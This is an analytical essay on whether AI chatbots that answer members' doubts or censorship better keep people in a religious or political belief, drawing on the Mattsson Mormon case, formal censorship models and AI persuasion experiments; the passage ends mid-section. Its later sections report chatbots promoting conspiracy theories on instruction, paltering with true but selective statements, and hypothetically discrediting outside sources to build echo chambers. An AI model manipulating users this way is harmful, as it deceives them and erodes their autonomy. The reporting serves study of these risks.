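# Answering Doubts with Personalized AI versus Censorship as Ways of Keeping People in a Belief

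## Two ways of keeping members in a belief

Religious bodies, political movements and states often want people to keep holding a belief on which the group rests, and they have two broad ways to achieve this. Blocking, or censorship, means preventing members from reaching outside content through filters, bans, removal or rules. Answering means replying to each member's own doubts with arguments for the community's belief. Answering used to require a priest, a party organiser or a patient relative, but a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text) can now do much of that work for every member at once. This raises the questions of which method keeps more people in the belief, and whether an AI that argues only one side respects a member's autonomy more than a ban does.

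Hans Mattsson encountered poor versions of both methods. Mattsson is a third-generation Swedish member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church), and from 2000 to 2005 he was an "area authority", a regional officer working under the church's apostles. His trouble began, the New York Times (2013) reported, when members who had gone online to prepare a Sunday school talk brought him material that contradicted the church's account of its own history. He dismissed it as anti-Mormon propaganda, then asked his superiors for help. A senior apostle came to Sweden and told a meeting that he had a manuscript in his briefcase that would prove the doubters wrong once it was published. The manuscript never appeared, and when Mattsson asked about it, he learned that asking was considered impertinent.

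So he read for himself and found credible evidence that Joseph Smith, the church's founder and prophet, had been a polygamist, along with historical anomalies in the Book of Mormon. When he started telling others, the official in charge of the local congregations ordered him not to discuss it with any member, including his wife and children. Mattsson ignored the order and started a discussion group that more than 600 people joined. In 2010 the church sent two of its top historians to Sweden to answer questions. The exchange was frank and at times testy, and it did not bring Mattsson back.

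If the church had seriously tried to block information, the members preparing their talk would have hit a filter, or obeyed a rule strong enough that they never typed the search. Jehovah's Witnesses have such a rule. Watchtower's *Protect Yourself From Apostasy* (2023), a page in the workbook for their meetings, says of apostates' teachings: "Never read them, reply to them, or repeat them." A 1986 Watchtower article responds to the objection that the truth will stand the test by warning that people who reasoned that way have fallen into serious doubt. Under a rule like that, Mattsson might well have gone on preaching what he had always preached, because nobody would have brought him the question. But one of the books he read was a biography of Smith by Richard Bushman, a Columbia historian who is himself a prominent Mormon, and a filter for hostile websites would have let it through. Members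 who find out by accident also have a second grievance, because they feel "tricked or betrayed", as Bushman told the newspaper.

Those same members could instead have someone who replies that evening. An answerer held to true statements could not deny the polygamy, which Bushman, a believer, treats as settled. It would have to argue that a man can have had several wives and still have been a prophet. The member would come away knowing the objection, and the community would be counting on him to find the reply good enough. The church itself has moved towards this approach. *Elder Ballard and the Retooling of CES Pedagogy* (Petersen, 2016) recounts a broadcast in which the church leader M. Russell Ballard told its religious educators that the days of meeting an honest question with "Don't worry about it!" were gone.

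Mattsson's case still doesn't do much to show that answering doubts works. The historians came late, after an apostle had brushed him off and he had done his own reading, so their visit is little evidence of what a prompt and candid answer would have done. Newspaper coverage is also selective, since a Swede whose doubts the apostle did settle would have had no story to tell. A believing blogger, in Nothing Wavering's *The New York Times and Shaken Faith in Sweden* (2013), was surprised to find Mattsson's story on the front page at all.

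### What belief retention measures

Belief retention is the share of the original members, including those who have since left the community, who still hold the belief after a given time. In an invented example, a community starts with 100 believers. Ten years later, 80 are still members, and 60 of those still believe. Of the 20 who left, 5 still believe but left because of a quarrel or a house move. Membership retention is therefore 80% and belief retention is 65%. A survey of current members would give a figure of 75%, since 60 of the 80 believe. If the community then expelled ten of the doubters, the survey figure would rise to 86% even though nobody had changed their mind.

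Mattsson's case shows that people can remain members after their faith weakens. In Mormon Stories' *Hans Mattsson*, a podcast interview, he said that he still went to church and loved the people there, but that he did not have the faith he used to have and could not go back to it. He counts as retained on the membership roll, but he is somewhere between belief and disbelief, which a yes-or-no question would not capture.

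The gap between public conformity and belief can be even wider. The Independent's *War of words breaks out among Jehovah's Witnesses* quotes a member, "John", who was unhappy with the official teaching but stayed because he feared losing his friends and family. Edward Hoefer, a former Mormon missionary, told PBS about people who had left the church without their families knowing. His group of former Mormons met every week in a coffee shop, where their families were unlikely to hear about it because Mormons may not drink coffee. The threat of losing friends and family can strongly affect attendance and what people say aloud without changing what they think.

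Beliefs also differ in depth of conviction, meaning how much they can withstand before the person gives them up. When Mattsson and his twin brother were about 12, their father told them that they were only going to church because their parents did, and that they needed to know for themselves. The boys wrote a list of questions, took it to the Pentecostals, the Lutherans and others, and read the Book of Mormon every day. Mattsson came out of this with a conviction that lasted through a mission to Britain and some four decades of church life. It was deep by any ordinary standard, but it gave way when he read the history. This suggests that nobody can judge depth by sincerity or even years of service, only by how a belief holds up when it is challenged.

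### Shlegeris's homeschoolers

In his 2025 essay *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes a scenario that includes both blocking and answering. He assumes that the disasters people usually worry about do not happen. Neither AI systems nor a small group of humans seizes power, people who no longer need to work still have an income, and no government dictates how far an AI may help its users shield their beliefs. He argues that something bad could still happen.

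Shlegeris argues that AI will make the outside world more frightening and make it easier to shield children from it. AI can tune media to capture attention, and it makes manipulation take so little effort that everyone is worth targeting, so parents will be right to fear the outside world. Shielding a child is exhausting today, but it becomes easy when an AI can write ten thousand novels that fit the family's values, teach calculus at the level of a top university without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message the child receives. Living in an enclave has meant worse job prospects, but that stops mattering when nobody needs a job. Shlegeris even adds biological immortality, so that the elders who made the rules never die.

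Some parents now want such shielding. In The American Conservative's *Children Of The Bubble*, a parent accepts that the children may have fewer friends because "at least they will have their souls". In *Why We're Surrounding Our Kids with AI*, homeschooling parents say they are already building AI friends and tutors for their children.

At the centre of the essay is a pastor who asks an AI what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. It depends, the AI replies: if members use AI to defend their faith they will grow more faithful, and if they do not, they will lose it. The plan it gives him consists of content filters, youth curricula that inoculate against doubt, and monitoring. Filters are blocking. The curricula come close to answering, except that they deal with doubts before anyone has them. The monitoring can serve either method, by catching a forbidden page or by picking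 out the member who needs a talk. So the two methods need not be rivals, and a community that could afford both would have little reason to choose. (Jehovah's Witnesses do some of each already. The publisher that forbids replying to apostates ran a study article in 2024 under the title "How to Overcome Doubts".)

Shlegeris says his more optimistic friends reply that people would not choose such an enclave in reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has thought everything through and made their beliefs and principles fit together. They expect that, given time and good arguments, the homeschoolers would notice that a young Earth does not match the geology. Shlegeris thinks his friends are generalising from themselves. He thinks most people would choose a belief that is core to who they are over a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed". In his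 view, a devout Christian who is told that a superintelligent AI finds the faith unfounded will drop the AI, perhaps for an equally good competitor that disagrees with it.

The scenario depends on this claim, which Shlegeris offers as his impression of people, without data, though it could be tested. He also says he is not confident that events will go this way.

Some readers of Shlegeris's essay thought that AI companies' published rules for their models would forbid a chatbot of this kind. Another reader doubted this. As he understood OpenAI's rules, leaders who control a chatbot's standing instructions could use them to keep members from seeing information that conflicts with the leaders' ideology. In the most interesting objection, a commenter suggested that perhaps nobody will sell a chatbot that stops its users from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would then meet an honest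 one eventually, through curiosity or chance, and if it cared about them it would patiently change their minds. The commenter was not very sure of this, and acknowledged that it depends on how tightly a community can isolate its members before it breaks some law. The reply was that an honest outside chatbot looks just like a predatory one from inside the community, and that it is reasonable to want an AI to watch over one's children's conversations with both. Shlegeris compared the whole arrangement to homeschooling, which America allows, and thought it illiberal to impose one approved way of reflecting on everybody.

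The leak objection is strongest against a community that relies on its filter. It is much weaker if members can reach outside sources but do not believe them. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a short piece of speculative fiction, describes such a future in politics. Trump's supporters use one reasoning AI and the far left another. A third, more accurate than either, is available to anyone but is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Few people switch to it, partly because the AI on the Trump side has become very good at making its users distrust it. Nobody in the story blocks anything. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence, but it shows that answering doubts could in principle keep people in a belief without censorship.

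### What an AI changes

In 2010 the church sent two historians to Sweden to answer members' questions. Giving each of the 600 people in Mattsson's group an hour alone with one adviser would have taken fifteen forty-hour weeks, not counting return visits. Knowledge was also limited. Mattsson, a senior official, did not know the history his members were asking about, and Bushman said people would be amazed by how many Mormons do not think Smith practised polygamy. An AI can search the church's published volumes of Smith's papers while the member waits, and it can reply to all 600 on the same night. How far such conversations shift beliefs has to be measured by experiment.

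Church members seem more open than their clergy to spiritual guidance from AI. A post on Roll to Disbelieve, a blog critical of Christianity, cites figures that 48% of practising Christians, but only 12% of pastors, would trust an AI's advice about growing spiritually. The post also quotes a writer on a Christian chatbot's website who worries that people now type at midnight the questions they once took to a pastor. However, people who say they would trust an AI's advice would not necessarily stay in a faith because of it.

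Someone in John's position cannot ask an elder a hard question without marking himself as a doubter, but he can ask a chatbot if he believes that nobody reads the logs. If the leaders do read them, they get a more detailed record of members' private doubts than they could before, and members who suspect this may go back to keeping quiet.

### What a direct test would compare

To find out which method retains belief better, a researcher would need four groups of believers who start out alike.

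| | No answering | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| **No blocking** | Neither: members meet outside content and handle their doubts alone | An AI replies to each member's doubts, and the outside stays open |
| **Blocking** | Outside content is out of reach, and doubts get no reply | Both, as in the pastor's plan |

After some months the researcher lifts the block and shows everyone the same strong objections, ideally in the words of people who hold them. The researcher measures belief in private before this exposure, just after it and again much later, and records attendance and public statements separately. Without the exposure, the blocked groups would probably look best simply because nothing had challenged them.

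Two ideas from psychology give reasons to expect the ranking to change once members encounter the objections. Reactance is the motive to recover a freedom that people feel they have lost or might lose, and it could make blocked material more attractive. Inoculation means making a belief more resistant by presenting weakened objections and refuting them before people encounter stronger ones, so members whose doubts have already been answered could be better able to resist the objections.

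The design would also show whether the methods help each other. Write R for belief retention in each group after the exposure. The quantity to look at is

(R with both − R with blocking only) − (R with answering only − R with neither).

If the interaction between censorship and answering doubts is positive, answering is more effective at keeping members in the belief with censorship than without it. If the interaction is negative, censorship makes answering less effective, for instance because members who notice the filter stop trusting the AI that came with it.

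Comparing existing communities cannot replace random assignment, because the communities that isolate themselves are not a random sample. A 28-year-old man raised in a conservative homeschooling circle wrote to The American Conservative about the "Benedict Option", a proposal that Christians withdraw into close communities of their own. He suspected that many of the parents it attracts crave control, and that it will not work for those parents. If he is right, poor results in sheltered communities might be due more to the parents than to the sheltering.

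Members also talk to one another, as the 600 Swedes did, so the researcher would have to assign whole congregations rather than individuals, and would need dozens of them. Few congregations would let a researcher decide at random whether they get a firewall for a year, and few ethics boards would allow it. No one appears to have run the four-way comparison, even on a small scale.

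## What theory predicts about blocking and answering

Without the four-way test, we can still work out what its result would depend on. Suppose that each year a member has a chance e of meeting a serious objection, and that an unanswered objection has a chance q of ending their belief. A community that neither blocks nor answers objections then loses a share eq of its believers each year.

Blocking stops a share b of the objections. Those that get through may do more harm than they would have done in the open, because the member also finds out that somebody was hiding them, so r multiplies their effect. Answering stops nothing. It defuses a share s of the objections, but it raises exposure by a share k, since nobody can answer an objection without discussing it, and some members will hear of it for the first time that way. The yearly losses are:

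- with blocking, e(1 − b)qr
- with answering, e(1 + k)q(1 − s)

Both expressions contain e and q, which cancel. Blocking therefore keeps more believers when

(1 − b)r < (1 + k)(1 − s).

A more hostile outside world makes the losses bigger under either method, but in this model it has no bearing on which method wins.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a member meets a serious objection once every five years on average (e = 0.2), and one in ten unanswered objections ends the belief (q = 0.1). The filter stops 70% of objections (b = 0.7) and makes the rest 1.5 times as harmful (r = 1.5). Answers defuse half of all objections (s = 0.5) and raise exposure by 10% (k = 0.1).

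| | Yearly loss | Still believe after 20 years | Still believe after one more objection that everyone meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 2.0% | 67% | 60% |
| **Blocking** | 0.9% | 83% | 71% |
| **Answering** | 1.1% | 80% | 76% |
| **Both** | 0.5% | 91% | 84% |

The last column adds the exposure that ends the proposed test. Blocking keeps slightly more believers than answering for twenty years, but then falls behind because it loses 15% of its remaining believers to the exposure, while answering loses only 5%.

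Even blocking's twenty-year lead depends on small differences in r and s, the share of objections that answers defuse. If r is 2 instead of 1.5, blocking loses 1.2% a year and answering does better. The two methods tie when r is about 1.83, or when r stays at 1.5 and s is about 59% instead of half. Nobody could guess either quantity that closely. Laboratory experiments on censorship give evidence about r, and experiments with persuasive chatbots and with advance refutation give evidence about s.

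The row for both methods multiplies all the factors together to get e(1 + k)(1 − b)qr(1 − s). This formula assumes that the filter catches the objections members learn from the answerer, but it can't, because those objections come from inside the community. Letting them through raises the yearly loss only from 0.50% to 0.55%. A more serious assumption is that members listen to the AI as willingly after they discover the filter as before. If they lose trust in the AI, s drops. With r at 2, a community that already answers doubts would lose more believers with a filter than without one if s fell below about 17%.

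The interaction formula for the four groups can give a negative result even when neither method interferes with the other. In the table's last column, it gives (84 − 71) − (76 − 60), or −3 percentage points, because blocking leaves fewer losses for answering to prevent. So a negative interaction in a real test wouldn't prove that the filter had damaged trust in the AI.

The model assumes that all members are equally firm in the belief, that nobody who leaves it returns, and that r and s stay constant for twenty years. All three assumptions are false of real communities. The third matters most, because r and s both depend on what members come to think of the people who run the filter and the AI.

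### What members infer from silence

Resentment is the obvious reason for r to exceed 1, but a perfectly calm member could also have grounds to take a gap in the record badly. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2015), in *State Censorship*, work this out for a ruler who fears a revolution. Journalists may or may not uncover some news about the regime. If they do, the ruler sees it too, and can suppress it at a cost. A citizen then decides whether to revolt. He knows what the ruler would like to hide, but when he hears nothing he can't tell whether there was nothing to report. The ruler suppresses a report when

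P(revolt | report) − P(revolt | silence) > cost of censoring.

The citizen allows for this, so silence counts against the ruler. How much it counts depends on how good the journalists are. In a simplified version with only good and bad news, let g be the chance that the news is good and d the chance that journalists discover it. If the ruler suppresses all the bad news, then

P(bad news | silence) = (1 − g) / (1 − dg).

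Suppose good and bad news are equally likely. If journalists find only a fifth of what happens, silence means bad news 56% of the time, which is only slightly above the initial 50%. If they find four fifths, silence means bad news 83% of the time.

In the full model, where news comes in every degree of good and bad, the ruler never hides all the bad news, even when censorship costs him nothing. He publishes the mildly bad items because people who heard nothing would imagine something worse. When censorship does cost him something, he would do better over the long run if he could commit to censoring slightly less than he is tempted to, since people would then be less suspicious when they heard no news. He might do this by passing a censorship law and punishing officials who depart from it, or by giving the job to someone with less at stake in the regime. Shadmehr and Bernhardt think this can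 work only for small reductions, because no official will allow a story that would bring the government down.

A local leader who says he doesn't know about Joseph Smith's wives may well be telling the truth, as Mattsson would have been for most of his career. An AI that has searched the whole archive can't plausibly claim ignorance, so its d is high. If d is 0.95, the formula puts the chance that an evasion hides bad news at 95%. An AI that dodges a question could therefore do more damage than an official who dodges it.

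At the other extreme, if the ruler suppresses everything, silence carries no information and the citizen's estimate stays where it began. The Jehovah's Witnesses' rule against reading apostates has something of this character, because a ban on all of their writing reveals nothing about any particular charge, whereas the removal of one article does. (Members may still wonder why there is a ban at all, which the model leaves out.)

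All this depends on citizens noticing that reports are missing and drawing conclusions from that. Blocking would work better than Shadmehr and Bernhardt predict on people who never think about what they haven't heard.

### How much to hide

Shadmehr and Bernhardt's ruler mostly decides report by report. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead announces a rule for what to disclose and keeps to it, and the audience updates its beliefs correctly. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, assume that the sender's payoff depends only on the audience's average estimate of how things stand. They ask when the sender's best rule is "upper censorship", which reveals everything below some cutoff and lumps together everything above it.

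They prove that this rule is best, whatever the audience believed beforehand, if and only if the sender's marginal utility is quasi-concave. Roughly, the sender's benefit from raising the audience's estimate by one more point must not fall and later rise again. A community would often meet this condition. If most members need to think moderately well of the evidence to stay, improving their estimate from very bad to bad keeps few of them, from bad to fair keeps many, and from good to excellent keeps few.

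An invented example shows why it can work to publish bad news exactly and keep good news vague, counterintuitive as that is. Suppose the evidence for a belief has a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and a member stays if the expected score is at least 60. If the community discloses nothing, the expected score is 50 and the member leaves. If it discloses every score, the member stays in 40% of cases. If it publishes the exact score only when it is below 20, and otherwise announces that the score is 20 or more, the member stays in 80% of cases, because scores from 20 to 100 average 60.

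A 2019 draft of *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk) adds that the sender should hide more if she is more biased or surer of what the audience wants, or if the audience is easier to persuade. In the example, the community can start hiding at 10 if a member would settle for an expected score of 55. If a community's AI has talked with each member for a year, the community can learn from those conversations roughly what each of them needs to hear. It then has reason to hide more, and to hide different things from different people.

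"Censorship" in this theory covers anything the sender leaves unsaid, including what a chatbot omits from an otherwise honest reply, so the theorem ranks disclosure rules and doesn't rank blocking against answering. It also assumes that the audience knows the rule and trusts the sender to follow it. A community that announced "we will tell you if it is worse than 20" would be strongly tempted to stay silent at 19, and a member who could learn the score elsewhere wouldn't depend on the announcement.

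Letting some people get past a block need not hurt the censor. *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) models a regime with a firewall that citizens can get past with some difficulty. The regime secures more compliance when the firewall is easy to get past than when it is hard. Opponents of the regime get past it to read the independent press, and they comply when the press reports something good. Supporters don't bother and read only state propaganda, which keeps them loyal. A religious community might likewise gain from letting its doubters read a historian like Bushman. But the gain depends on independent sources sometimes being favourable, and the model's result is about compliance, which doesn't require belief.

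### Whether answering replaces blocking or needs it

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a dictator who survives by convincing the public, rightly or wrongly, that he is competent. Citizens can't observe competence, so they judge by their living standards, state propaganda and what an informed elite tells them through independent media. The dictator can divide one budget among propaganda, censoring the media, co-opting the elite (buying its cooperation) and equipping the police.

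In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier version of the theory, Guriev and Treisman find that censorship and co-optation both complement propaganda, meaning that each makes propaganda more valuable to a dictator. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes for each other, so a ruler who has one needs less of the other. In some equilibria the ruler combines propaganda with a co-opted elite, and in others with censorship. Where he censors, an economic slump leads him to shift spending towards both censorship and propaganda. A natural reading is that propaganda works only while informed people don't contradict it, and the ruler can either censor those people or pay them to keep quiet.

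If a community's chatbot works like a dictator's propaganda, acquiring one gives the leaders more reason to filter what members see. The retention model suggests the reverse, because in it each method reduces the need for the other. Which prediction is right probably depends on how well the chatbot's answers hold up when members check them. A chatbot that denied Smith's polygamy would need a filter, because a member could quickly disprove the denial with a search engine, but there would be much less need for one if the chatbot admitted it. The church's case also differs from the dictator's, because people can keep checking a claim of economic competence against their living standards, while many religious claims face no such regular test.

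### Warnings issued in advance

Refuting an objection is one way to raise s, but a leader can also act before the member hears the objection, without refuting anything. In *Evidential Preemption*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2021) uses the term evidential pre-emption for cases where a speaker makes a claim and adds that others will dispute it, implying that their evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already allowed for it. Unlike inoculation, this gives the listener no counter-argument and suggests that none is needed.

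Begby argues that a listener can be rational to go along with this. If I am justified in taking your word for something, I am also justified in assuming that you have weighed the evidence on it properly. Your warning about what others will say is part of your assessment of that evidence. So the trust that covers the claim covers the warning as well, and when the objection arrives I have little reason to change my mind. Begby thinks that this opens the way to a kind of manipulation he calls "epistemic grooming", though he also sees honest uses. (A doctor who tells a patient what she will read online about a vaccine might be one.)

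Bayes' rule shows how much such a warning could achieve:

new odds = old odds × P(objection | belief true) / P(objection | belief false).

Suppose a church member is 90% sure of her belief. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a sincere outsider would raise a certain objection if the belief were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. Hearing the objection should lower her confidence to about 69%. But if her pastor has persuaded her that outsiders resent the faith and have a 90% chance of raising the objection whether the belief is true or false, hearing it should leave her confidence unchanged at 90%.

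In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Tim Butzer (2024) replies that the warning itself gives the listener a reason for doubt. If a stranger told you that it is 2 PM but that other people may say it is 4 PM, you would trust her less than if she had only said it is 2 PM. Similarly, a member who learns from her pastor that sincere and informed people reject the faith should immediately become less sure. If her confidence doesn't change when she later meets those people, that is because she has already adjusted it. Butzer accepts that an expert's warning can entitle us to dismiss a pundit, but he thinks this is entirely due to the expertise, since we would have dismissed the pundit without a warning.

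Begby replies, in a passage Butzer quotes, that if I have long trusted Smith with good reason and know nothing about Jones, then without Smith's warning I might have had to take Jones seriously. Butzer answers that Smith has still told me that an apparently credible person disagrees, and that this should count for something at once. He seems right, although he concedes that the effect may be small when Smith is a known expert. He also grants that pre-emption often succeeds as rhetoric, and a community that only wants to keep its believers needs nothing more. Whether those believers are also being reasonable matters more for their autonomy. Robin McKenna, reviewing Begby's book *Prejudice*, points out that philosophers who judge beliefs by how reliably they track the truth would fault a believer whose surroundings keep exposing her to falsehoods, however well she handles her evidence.

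If Butzer is right that whether an answer persuades people depends on their trust in its source, a community should want an answerer that its members already trust for other reasons. For example, the AI tutor in Shlegeris's scenario would have taught the child calculus correctly for years before anyone asked it about the age of the Earth.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two structures that are often confused. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, whether because they chose like-minded friends or because a state censored the news. In an echo chamber, members may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community where insiders are trusted far more than outsiders, where the community creates this difference by discrediting outsiders and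 building up its own people, and where membership requires agreement with core beliefs that support the difference in trust.

Exposure to missing information can break up a bubble, because the person inside has no particular reason to dismiss it, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or may strengthen the belief. Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that everyone outside the group is controlled by ghosts from Mars and will call its members lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the prediction has come true and the leader looks wiser. In the Bayesian calculation above, an objection makes a member more confident if she thinks it is more likely to be raised if the belief is true than if it is false. If she puts those probabilities at 90% and 60%, her confidence would rise from 90% to about 93%.

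Nguyen also gives the real example of Edgar Welch, who took an assault rifle to a Washington pizza restaurant to investigate an online theory that a child trafficking ring operated there. He found no captive children and gave himself up. Members of the forum that had spread the theory concluded that Welch was a paid actor.

Blocking by itself produces a bubble, but answers that teach members to distrust critics can produce an echo chamber even when every website stays open. Suppose a member asks an AI about Smith's wives. The AI could set out the records, argue that they are compatible with his being a prophet, and recommend Bushman's biography. Or it could answer the charge and add that the historians who press it have always hated the church. Either reply might settle her doubt that evening, but the second would also lower her trust in those historians. After a hundred such conversations,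 each about a different source, she would have nobody left to believe except the AI. Nguyen, drawing on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, describes how the American radio host Rush Limbaugh did this with his listeners, explaining opposing views in ways that attacked both the views and the integrity of anyone who held them. A chatbot could do the same for whichever source had just unsettled a particular member.

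This means that s in the retention model could climb from 0.5 year after year as the member runs out of outsiders she trusts, and that she would still be protected if she left home, as she would not be with a filter. It also means that access is a poor measure of openness. Nguyen makes this point against researchers who cite data that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites as proof that echo chambers don't exist. The data are evidence only against bubbles, because people can read what they don't believe.

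Distrust of outsiders can be reasonable. Nguyen observes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most of the people around him. So a community that distrusts outsiders may still be right, and an observer learns little from that distrust about whether the community's belief is true.

Nguyen may exaggerate how well an echo chamber holds. He writes that mere exposure to outside information "will have no effect" on people who have learned to distrust every outside source, yet he also remarks that recent empirical research has largely neglected echo chambers, and his own evidence is mostly illustrative. Mattsson's history suggests that teaching members to distrust outsiders doesn't protect them against an insider who has read the same documents. Mattsson dismissed the first critical material he saw, as Nguyen would predict, but one of the books he later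 read was by a fellow Mormon.

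## Experiments in which AI conversations change beliefs

The retention model depends heavily on s, the share of objections that answers defuse. Nobody appears to have measured s in a real community. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that measure people's beliefs before and after they chat with an AI arguing one side of a question. Most of these experiments test whether the AI can talk people out of a belief, so they are evidence about how persuasive an opponent outside the community might be as much as about how well the community could answer its members' doubts.

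*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) began this line of work. The researchers chose conspiracy theories because many psychologists thought that such beliefs satisfy emotional needs and that evidence would do little to change them. Americans described a theory they believed and their reasons for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo spent about eight minutes arguing against those reasons. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), their belief fell 16.8 points more than that of a control group who chatted about something else. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief among participants in the first experiment had not risen again after ten days or after two months. The effect was only 5.8 points among those who rated the theory extremely important to how they see the world.

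These exact figures need some caution. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper after Costello, Pennycook and Rand found inconsistencies in their dataset. The corrected data they released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers, and the summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

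### What makes the conversations work

A community building its own chatbot would want to know which part of such a conversation persuades people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by removing one element at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,290 people to the standard conversation or one of seven variants, five of which changed what the AI did or what participants heard about it.

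| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI rebuts the person's reasons with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers say beforehand that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
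| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

The other two variants changed only how the researchers measured belief, and belief fell by similar amounts (13.3 and 10.3 points). Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the standard one. In those conversations the AI made fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the others. It still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. So a chatbot that offers a doubting member only sympathy and stories may achieve little. Because the instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, the experiment can't show which matters most.

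The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, against 1.4 in a control group. A single message replying to the person's stated reasons had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Of those who had leaned towards their theory, 23% leaned against it after the dialogue and 17% after the single message.

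Participants did not resist measurably more if many of their friends and relatives shared the belief, if they were religious, or if they had already heard many counterarguments. Even among the quarter with the most support from friends and relatives, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control chat did. But people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their beliefs less. This could mean that a community can protect a belief by letting its members hear weak versions of objections, which is close to what inoculation does. It could also mean that stubborn people find every counterargument weak.

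The experiments could reliably detect only large differences, so their failure to detect one is weak evidence that there was none. Each comparison in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. In the second, the comparison between message and dialogue could detect a difference of about a third of the effect. The results are therefore compatible with a warning about the AI's intentions having reduced its 10.9-point effect by about 6 points, or not at all. The finding on religiosity concerns religious people's belief in conspiracy theories, and nobody in the experiment argued against their religion. The participants were also less religious than Americans in general, with 45% of them Christian compared with 62% of the population.

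### Arguing for a false belief

An AI may not need the facts on its side to change beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI that was not required to be accurate argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. The participants were unsure about the theory, starting at about 55 on the 100-point scale. Among the 1,092 people in the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference in size that chance could easily explain. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative.

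The AI moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. The averages don't show this difference, which matters for retention. The AI could persuade many people that there might be something in a theory, but it less often made them firm believers.

In another experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

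The remaining effect shows how much a one-sided AI can influence beliefs without lying. The researchers call the method paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for instance by leaving out context. Even under a rule that each sentence must be true, a community's AI could accurately quote every contemporary who admired Joseph Smith and never mention the others.

After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A community that answers doubts with falsehoods could expect a similar drop when a member finds out. But the correction came at once, from the same researchers, to people with no attachment to the theory. These people also learned the facts and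 the deception together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each lowered belief. Bushman's remark that Mormons who learn the history by accident feel tricked suggests that the deception has some effect of its own.

AI models also differ in whether they will promote a belief when told to. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Shlegeris's devout Christian, who is looking for an equally good AI that shares his view, might have to try models from more than one company.

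### When there are few facts

An AI can draw on decades of published rebuttals to the best-known conspiracy theories, but many doubts in a religious or political community concern matters with no such record. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conspiracy theories about events so recent that little was known about them. One experiment took place within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another within days of the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. In both, talking with the AI lowered belief in a conspiracy by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. It also lowered belief more than a fact sheet did, by 5.6 points after the first event and 6.5 after the second.

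Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI argued less from evidence than it had in conversations about older theories. It more often pointed out what nobody yet knew, asked questions meant to make people reflect, and stressed the value of credible sources. The effect was about half as large as in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, but well above zero. A community's AI could also appeal to what is unknown to defend a belief, for example by telling a member that historians know too little about the 1830s to settle the charge against Smith.

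The researchers also looked for effects on beliefs the conversation had not covered. Two months later a second man was charged with trying to kill Trump. People who had talked with the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. After the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up found no significant effect on beliefs about an attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan, although the same people scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. So one conversation may change how someone responds to the next rumour, but the evidence is mixed.

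### Conversation, accuracy and time

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 AI models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues with 76,977 people. A conversation changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more in another.

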